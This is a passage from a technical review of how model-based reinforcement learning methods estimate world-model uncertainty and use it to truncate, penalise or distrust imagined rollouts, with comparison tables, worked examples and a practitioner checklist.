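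Their filter instead scores the transition, meaning the latent state together with the action. It uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the spread of the predictors' combined distribution with their average individual spread. For two predictors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the score in one dimension is

$$\ln 2 - \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}\right)$$

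The score is zero when the predictions agree and approaches $\ln 2$ when they no longer overlap. To set the alarm threshold $\epsilon$, the method takes a high quantile of the scores in each held-out trajectory, then a conformal quantile of those values across trajectories. This limits false alarms on new trajectories that resemble the training data, but it does not guarantee that a wrong prediction will trigger the alarm.

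The filter then computes a safety value for each latent state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is negative in known failures, $u$ is the disagreement on the transition that led to $z$, $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor, and $z'$ is the next imagined state. The trained version also includes a discount. Because the formula takes a minimum over time, one crossing of the threshold keeps the value negative even if disagreement falls afterward. In the pole example, a threshold of 0.08 would mark the first transition as unsafe, even though disagreement on the next one is only 0.05.

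Scoring the transition improved detection of unsafe states in the car experiment. With 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures in the training data, the filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states, compared with 87% for a detector that used the density of latent states and actions together and 56% for one that used only the density of latent states. Loosening the threshold by 0.3 lowered the filter's figure to 43%.

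In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and variance of the predictors' means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

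The divergence gave the best success rate, though not the fewest failures. With the uncertainty-aware filter, a real robot arm playing Jenga also knocked the tower over less often when researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled it.

None of these tests compares disagreement with real error over a long rollout. The "model error" the paper reports is the world model's average training loss on the trajectories the robot followed, which depends mainly on reconstruction and one-step prediction. The filter's memory would help with the unfamiliar starts in *Biased Dreams*, where disagreement began high, but not with the familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when their method classifies the transition as familiar.

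### Doubt carried along the rollout

Wen and colleagues' method, the Lucid World Model, needs no ensemble. It works in models whose latent state consists of categories and interprets the transition network's outputs as amounts of evidence. If the total evidence for a transition is $S$ and a constant $W$ represents the weight of prior ignorance, the doubt is

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

With $W = 2$, eight units of evidence give a doubt of 0.2, and no evidence gives a doubt of 1. The prediction mixes the evidence with a uniform guess, whose share equals the doubt. An extra training term pushes the evidence toward zero, so it should stay high only for transitions that the data support. A standard DreamerV3 network always gives the uniform guess a share of 1%, which is equivalent to 198 units of evidence for every transition, familiar or not.

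The method turns each doubt into a trust value between 0 and 1 and multiplies these values along the rollout:

$$\tau_k = \frac{1 - u_k}{1 - 0.01}, \qquad C_n = \tau_1 \tau_2 \cdots \tau_n$$

Suppose doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and at its minimum of 0.01 everywhere else. Trust then falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and stays at 0.37. Wen and colleagues also tried passing doubt through the imagined state. In a trained cheetah model, this carried hardly any doubt from one step to the next, so doubt was no higher at step 15 than at step 1. Multiplying trust avoids this problem because doubt at one step lowers trust at every later step.

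They tested doubt on four kinds of world model and compared it with other measures, including a five-member latent ensemble. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze and measured how well each signal separated images of the new room from familiar ones. In another, they replaced the walker's actions with random ones and divided the signal under random actions by the signal under the original actions.

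| World model | New room, AUC: doubt | New room, AUC: ensemble | Random actions, ratio: doubt | Random actions, ratio: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 3.11 | 1.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 3.13 | 1.53 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 5.62 | 4.18 |

An AUC of 0.33 means that the ensemble usually disagreed less in the new room than in the familiar maze. The room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, arranged differently. The random-action ratios are harder to interpret because they show that a signal responds to unusual actions, but not that it ranks errors correctly. Adding a constant to a signal would also move its ratio toward 1 without changing any ranking.

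A separate test did use real prediction error. In each run, the researchers had the model predict 15 steps ahead from 480 real states, discarded the 20% of predicted steps with the lowest trust, and measured how much the average error of the remaining steps fell. On a cheetah model that learned from images, it fell by 32% when they ranked steps by accumulated trust and by 19% when they ranked them by one-step doubt.

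As in Singh's tests, a simple step counter is a strong baseline, and over all steps it matched trust on three tasks. The researchers therefore also discarded the least trusted fifth of predictions separately at each step number, where a counter can't distinguish between predictions. Averaged over ten runs on four tasks, discarding by trust then removed 11.0% of the error, compared with 6.8% for one-step doubt and 3.6% for the entropy of the prediction.

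Trust thus contains some information about error beyond rollout length, but much of its decline comes from length alone. Late in training, one cheetah model's doubt averaged 0.096. If doubt stayed at that level, trust would fall to about a quarter after 15 steps, however accurate the rollout was. Doubt also isn't proportional to error. During training, one-step doubt roughly halved while one-step error fell 25-fold.

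Accumulated trust can't recover after a doubtful step, so it addresses the unfamiliar starts in *Biased Dreams*. From familiar starts it would also decline, but mostly because the number of steps grows. The error test covers 15 steps instead of 50 and checks ranking but not coverage, so it better supports using trust to choose among imagined steps than to estimate error. When an agent in the survival game Crafter used trust to help choose among eight imagined futures, its deaths fell modestly, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

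### Predicting errors in generated video

Generative world models have a similar problem, because their rollouts can look convincing while departing from the true dynamics. Hansen and Wang (2026) call this "hallucination" in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks. In one type of hallucination, the model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. In another, the ball in a game of Pong jumped back into play after a point.

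Their model compresses each video frame into a set of codes, then generates the next frame's codes by removing noise in several stages. They propose three warning signals, none of which needs extra training:

- The round-trip residual turns the predicted codes into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much the codes change.
- Flow instability measures how much the predicted result moves between the later stages of noise removal.
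- Inter-seed variance repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures how much the results differ.

Busy scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the average amount of motion in the task.

They compared the signals with real rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, about 1.6 seconds each. All three had a Spearman correlation of about 0.80 with the error. Their AUCs for detecting rollouts that were no better than repeating the last frame were between 0.92 and 0.94.

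However, scene motion alone had an AUC of 0.927 on that test, higher than the round-trip residual's 0.919 and barely below the other two signals. This is probably because the error measure compares the rollout with a forecast that repeats the last frame, which is hard to beat in a nearly still scene. Dividing a signal by motion also raises it in still scenes, so part of the correlation may reflect how much each scene moves rather than what the model has learned. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting when the model ignored its actions, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion.

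These signals could also miss a rollout that has returned to familiar states. If the model predicts a wrong but familiar maze, decoding it to an image and encoding it again should leave it almost unchanged. The variance between random seeds is low if they all lead to the same familiar scene. Because that variance comes from a single network, it also partly measures the randomness that the network has learned to predict, not its lack of knowledge. Hansen and Wang checked their signals against real error only over short sequences from training tasks, and they didn't test whether the signals fall while the error grows.

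Hansen and Wang also disagree with *Biased Dreams* about the cause. Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to a lack of data. On ten new tasks, their model's image predictions were initially 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, on a standard scale of image quality. After fine-tuning on 50 trajectories per task, collected by seeking out high round-trip residuals, they were 3.0 decibels better. *Biased Dreams* instead suggests that the design of the latent model may be the cause, and its rollouts accumulated error even from familiar states. Both could be right about different failures. One test would be to add recordings of what really happens after the unfamiliar starts, retrain the model, and see whether its rollouts still drift back to the familiar states.

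## Deciding when to stop, penalise or distrust a rollout

A program that plans, or trains a policy, inside a learned model needs a rule for how far to rely on each rollout. It can keep every rollout short, end a rollout once the uncertainty gets too high, or let the rollout continue and lower the reward for uncertain steps. The requirements on the uncertainty estimate differ between these rules.

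### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization) in 2019. It doesn't use uncertainty to set the length of a rollout. As Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it, the method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the transitions.
2. Retrain the ensemble on the stored transitions.
3. Pick stored states at random and roll out the current policy from each for $k$ steps, using a randomly chosen member for each prediction.
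4. Train the policy on the simulated transitions.

The user sets the rollout length $k$ in advance, usually with a schedule that increases it during training. Because the rollouts branch off from real states, short ones can still cover a long task. For example, a ten-step rollout can start from step 300 of a balancing episode, so the model doesn't have to predict the first 300 steps.

The weakness of a schedule is that it treats the model as equally accurate in every state. It applies the same $k$ to a rollout that starts with the pole upright, which might stay accurate for fifty steps, and to one that starts at 11°, which might leave the training data on its second step.

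### Stopping at a threshold

*MOReL* (2020) is a method for offline learning, in which the policy has to learn from a fixed dataset and can't collect new experience. It labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown:

1. Predict the next state with every ensemble member.
2. Compute the largest difference between any two predictions.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, continue the rollout.
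4. Otherwise, give a reward of $-\kappa$ and move to an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit.

The penalty $\kappa$ prevents the policy from benefiting from an early stop. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away. If rollouts ended at the first unknown state with no penalty, a policy that reached an unknown state in five steps would score −5, while one that reached the goal would score −50. Reaching the goal scores higher only if $\kappa$ is above 45.

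MACURA, the 2024 method of Frauenknecht and colleagues, adapts its threshold to the model. In each round, it starts many rollouts from stored states and computes the average pairwise divergence between members after the first step. Let $\hat u_k$ be the 95th percentile of these values in round $k$. After $K$ rounds, the threshold is

$$u_{\max} = \frac{\xi}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat u_k$$

where $\xi$ is a factor that the user tunes. A rollout continues, and its transitions go into the training data, until the divergence reaches $u_{\max}$ or the rollout reaches ten steps. If $\xi = 1$ and every step had an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, about 60% of rollouts would reach the ten-step limit.

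With this kind of threshold, where a rollout stops depends on how the uncertainties rank, not on their size. Doubling every uncertainty also doubles the threshold, so the same rollouts stop at the same steps. But the threshold only compares a step's uncertainty with that of the model's other predictions, so if the model is poor everywhere, most of its steps will still pass.

The ten-step limit is necessary because steps below the threshold still contain some error. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions in the trusted region, and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. Over $T$ steps, the model can overstate a policy's total reward by at most

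$$2\, r_{\max}\, \Delta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (t+1)$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 1.0 over ten steps, where the largest possible discounted return is 9.6. Over 100 steps, the bound is 54 and the largest possible return is 63, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

On a simulated humanoid, MACURA learned well with intermediate values of $\xi$. High values led to model exploitation. Low values also made learning unstable, probably because the remaining data were too narrow. Strict limits had a similar effect with Infoprop. Two fixed thresholds destabilised learning at different stages of training. Learning diverged when the researchers replaced the pairwise divergence with a one-versus-rest score, a type that Lu and colleagues had found to rank errors poorly.

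Infoprop-Dyna, the later method of Frauenknecht and colleagues, limits both Infoprop's one-step information loss and its running total. After each retraining, it computes the one-step loss for every stored real transition and uses these losses to set both limits for each state dimension. The one-step limit is the 99th percentile of the losses, and the limit on the total is 100 times their 1st percentile. A rollout ends when any dimension exceeds either limit. For example, if the 1st percentile for a dimension is 2 bits, the limit on its total is 200 bits, which a rollout losing 4 bits per step in that dimension reaches after 50 steps. The researchers used the same settings for all their main experiments.

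### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

*MOPO* (2020) keeps uncertain steps but makes them less attractive. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) sets it out as pseudocode, which amounts to the following:

1. Train an ensemble on the fixed dataset.
2. Roll out the current policy for $h$ steps from states in the dataset.
3. Replace each reward $r$ with $\tilde r = r - \lambda\, u(s, a)$, where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ a weight.
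4. Train the policy on these rewards and return to step 2.

MOPO's guarantee requires the penalty at every step to be at least as large as the effect of the model's error on future reward. The penalised total then can't exceed the real total, and the learned policy should do about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small. In practice, $u$ is an ensemble score, and nobody has shown that it is large enough to meet this requirement. MOPO tried values of 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the rollout length $h$ in each environment.

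Penalised rewards depend on the size of the uncertainty estimates as well as their ranking. Suppose route A has a predicted reward of 80 and a total uncertainty of 5, while route B has a predicted reward of 100, a total uncertainty of 20 and a real reward of only 60. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalised rewards are 70 and 60, so the policy learns to take A. If every uncertainty were ten times too small, the penalised rewards would be 79 and 96, and the policy would learn to take B. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would fix this. But if only B's uncertainty were ten times too small, B would have the higher penalised reward at every $\lambda$.

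Lu and colleagues found direct evidence that the size of an uncertainty penalty matters. The ensemble standard deviation and its square, the variance, give the same ranking. On the hopper, however, some policies trained with the standard deviation as the penalty did well, while none trained with the variance did. On the half-cheetah, the variance brought large gains.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), the follow-up whose uncertainty Singh tested, uses a MOPO-style penalty. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz reproduced the method in simulation for *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). They found that policies trained without the penalty earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger $\lambda$ narrowed the gap between reward in the model and in the simulator. A narrower gap means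 that the predicted reward is more accurate, but not necessarily that the policy is better, because the penalty also lowered the task reward in the model.

The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | What the user sets | What the uncertainty must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed short rollouts | Number of steps | Nothing |
| Stop at a one-step threshold | Cut-off, usually a percentile, and a maximum length | Ranking of one-step errors |
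| Stop at an accumulated limit | Total allowed along a rollout | Ranking, and comparable sizes from step to step |
| Subtract from the reward | Weight $\lambda$ and number of steps | Ranking and a stable scale |

### Recent tests

Zymla and colleagues used a disagreement threshold to train the dynamics model itself. Because the later steps of a long rollout are mostly error early in training, they ended each training rollout when the average disagreement across a batch reached the threshold, but not before step 4 or after step 32. They set the threshold to the disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase. As the model improved, disagreement fell and the rollouts grew longer.

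They tested this on about six million transitions from a simulated ANYmal-D, the same type of four-legged robot as in Singh's tests. Errors are in standard deviations of the state.

| Training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stop at the threshold | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

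For the last two methods, the final column gives the number of steps needed to match the accuracy of training on 32 steps. The threshold saved 72% of the rollout steps, compared with 66% for always using 8 steps. Its clearer benefit was lower error at 160 steps.

Zymla and colleagues then trained new models with the same sequence of rollout lengths that the threshold had produced, but without measuring uncertainty. These models were equally accurate, within the variation between random seeds. The gain therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. Disagreement helped find a good schedule automatically, but it didn't need to show which individual rollouts were wrong. Policies trained in the resulting model were not clearly better than those trained in the model that always used 32 steps.

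The rule's effect also depended on the method used to estimate uncertainty. With dropout, rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum throughout training for two of the three dropout rates, and errors then grew quickly at longer horizons.

*DiffusionRollout* (Yoo, Koo et al., 2026) uses uncertainty to decide how much of each prediction to keep. Its model forecasts physical fields, such as chemical concentrations or gas flows, six frames at a time. Keeping all six means using the later, less accurate frames as inputs to the next prediction, while keeping only one requires six times as many network calls, each of which adds error. The method draws two samples of the six frames, measures how much they differ at each frame, and keeps every frame up to the last one where the difference is below a threshold. If no frame qualifies, it keeps only the first.

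The table gives the relative error over about 100 frames. The rate-of-change rule uses a threshold on how much the predicted field changes between frames, and needs no uncertainty estimate.

| System | Always keep six | Best fixed number | Rate-of-change rule | Uncertainty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting chemicals | 0.462 | 0.406 (two frames) | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| Turbulent gas | 0.323 | 0.321 (two frames) | 0.320 | 0.307 |
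| Separating mixture | 0.289 | 0.267 (three frames) | 0.256 | 0.254 |
| Uneven diffusion | 0.029 | 0.027 (five frames) | not reported | 0.026 |

On the reacting chemicals, the uncertainty rule cut the error by 15% compared with always keeping six frames, but by only 4% compared with always keeping two. It clearly beat the rate-of-change rule only on the turbulent gas. The uncertainty rule avoids a search for the best fixed number of frames, which differed between systems, but the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each system.

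Truncation mattered more in a test where a planner searched for good actions. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make policies already trained with MBPO cope with changes such as a heavier body or different friction. At every real step, their planner simulates the future, shifts each predicted state slightly in the direction that lowers its predicted value, and looks for actions that still do well. Both the shifts and the search can lead to states unlike the training data, so the planner cuts off a rollout when the largest pairwise difference between ensemble members' predictions exceeds a threshold.

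On a simulated reaching arm, the planner with this cut-off did better than the original policy, which acts without using the model. Without the cut-off, the planner did worse than that policy.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* goes further and treats entering an uncertain region as a failure. Inside the model, it trains a filter that replaces a policy's unsafe actions with the nearest allowed ones. The filter earns +1 for each step on which the state is safe and Infoprop's one-step information loss is below a limit. Otherwise it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. If the rollout ends after $T$ successful steps, the filter's total discounted reward is

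$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total of 0 corresponds to 69 steps before failure, and a total of 90 corresponds to about 298 steps. The filtered policy then collects real data, and retraining the model on this data expands the region where its uncertainty is low.

On a cart and pole that had to reach a goal and on a two-legged walker, this method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three alternatives. No run on the cart and pole had more than one failure. A method without a safety filter earned more reward on both tasks. On the walker, the safer method's policy stopped improving, which suggests that the region where the model is certain is hard to expand when the state has many dimensions. The alternatives differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in failures came from avoiding uncertain regions.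 The method's safety also depends on the model being accurate wherever it is certain, and would be undermined if the members agreed on wrong predictions.

### Searching for good plans also finds errors

Model exploitation can occur even when a model's errors average zero, because the search picks the plans with the highest predicted returns. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and each predicted return has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest prediction will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With 10 plans the figure is 1.5, and with a million it is 4.9.

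Real differences between plans reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the plans' true returns and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted return among 1,000 plans is about 4.6 above average, but on average only half of that advantage is real. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true returns, only a fifth is real.

A good detector may not be enough either. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans rest on overestimates of 5 standard deviations, and a detector catches 95% of them. The best of the five that remain will look about 6.2 standard deviations too good, compared with about 3.2 for the best of the 900 sound plans, so the planner will almost certainly choose a bad plan. The detector would have to catch 99.95% of bad plans to have a 95% chance of stopping all 100.

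That calculation assumes that the detector misses bad plans at random, but training with an uncertainty penalty favours the bad plans it misses and repeats the search over many updates. A detector can therefore score much better on recorded data than on the plans a planner selects.

A partial remedy is to search with one model and rescore the winning plan with another, trained on separate data. If the two models' errors are independent, the second score has no selection bias, because the search never used it. Rescoring doesn't help with errors that both models share, such as leaving out the same wall.

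### The dispute over uncertainty penalties

*COMBO* (2021) avoids uncertainty estimates, which it calls "challenging and unreliable" for deep networks. Like MOPO, it trains a policy offline on model rollouts, but it lowers the estimated future reward (the Q-value) of states and actions outside the dataset and leaves the reward itself unchanged. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, it scored 64.1 on average, against about 37 for MOPO.

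Lu and colleagues replied that this result didn't show whether the problem was the uncertainty estimate, the implementation or the whole approach of penalising rewards. They kept MOPO's method but used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5. They also adjusted $\lambda$ automatically during training to meet a fixed target. With these settings on every task, the average score was 49.0, 43% higher than in their own runs of MOPO, which they had tuned separately for each task. Taking the better of two settings on each task raised the average to 57.8.

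Searching for the best settings on each task raised the average to 65.2. This version beat COMBO on seven of the twelve tasks, but the difference in the averages is much smaller than the variation between runs. Much of MOPO's weakness therefore came from its settings, and uncertainty penalties can match COMBO, which doesn't use them.

The results also support part of *COMBO*'s criticism. With the standard deviation as the penalty, the best $\lambda$ ranged across tasks from about 1 to 37, and the best rollout length from 12 to 47 steps. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't find these values by running candidate policies, and Lu and colleagues look forward to better ways of evaluating policies offline. Their single setting, which is the fairest comparison for such a user, scored well below COMBO. But *COMBO* also reports that it has no offline way to choose settings that work across datasets.

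On five of six tasks with a simulated robot hand, the tuned penalty did worse than a leading model-free method. The researchers suspect that the model failed to capture the rare rewards in these tasks, which suggests that the uncertainty estimates were not the only problem.

A newer approach measures disagreement by its effect on future reward. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) estimates the value of the next state under each ensemble member, keeps the $k$ lowest values $q_i$, and averages them with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$. If four members give values of 10, 9.5, 9 and 4, the estimate with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 5$ is about 5.3, compared with a plain average of 8.1. Disagreement about a quantity that doesn't affect future reward doesn't lower the estimate. But if all members predict the same wrong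 state, the estimate is as wrong as the plain average.

### Failure with a perfect model

Truncated rollouts can cause a policy to fail even if the model is exact. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that offline training still failed when the true dynamics replaced the learned model. The cause is how these methods learn future reward. They update the value of a state and action toward

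$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's action there. If a state only ever appears as the last state of a rollout, training uses its Q-value as a target but never corrects it.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one position per step, the dataset covers positions 0 to 5, and each rollout lasts three steps. Position 8 can appear only at the end of a rollout that starts from 5, so the value network is never trained there. If the network happens to output 50 at position 8 and the true value is 0, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimates become 49.5 at position 7, 49.0 at position 6 and 48.5 at position 5. The policy learns to walk toward position 8 for a reward that doesn't exist. More rollouts of the same length won't help, because none of them takes an action from position 8. Online training could correct the estimate, because the robot could walk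 to position 8 and observe the rewards that follow.

Ensemble disagreement doesn't reveal this problem, because the dynamics are correct. Stopping rollouts earlier can even create more such states. Longer rollouts move the edge further out, which may partly explain why Lu and colleagues got better results with them, although they didn't test this explanation. COMBO lowers Q-values outside the data, which are the estimates that are wrong in this case, so its advantage over the original MOPO may not have come only from avoiding unreliable uncertainty estimates.

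### A checklist

1. Measure the error at each horizon on whole held-out episodes. Don't use the model beyond the point where it does worse than repeating the last state or predicting the average.
2. Check whether the uncertainty ranks errors better than the step number and the size of the predicted movement do. If it doesn't, use fixed short rollouts.
3. Look for false agreement. Test known contacts and limits, change one input at a time, and compare members with different architectures. For a latent model, decode the physical quantities that matter and compare them with real outcomes.
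4. To stop at a threshold, set it from held-out data and count both the large errors it misses and the good steps it rejects. Keep a maximum length as well.
5. To penalise the reward, check the error-to-spread ratio at every horizon and in different kinds of state. If the ratio varies widely, correct the spread before tuning $\lambda$, or stop at a threshold instead.
6. Find out what value the training program gives to the last state of a rollout. If predicted returns change sharply with the rollout length, suspect the edge-of-reach problem.
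7. Repeat the ranking and threshold tests on rollouts that the planner or trained policy has chosen, in a simulator if one is available.
8. Run the policy briefly on the real system, with safeguards, and compare its reward with the prediction. If it falls well short, add the new data, retrain the model and start again from the first step.
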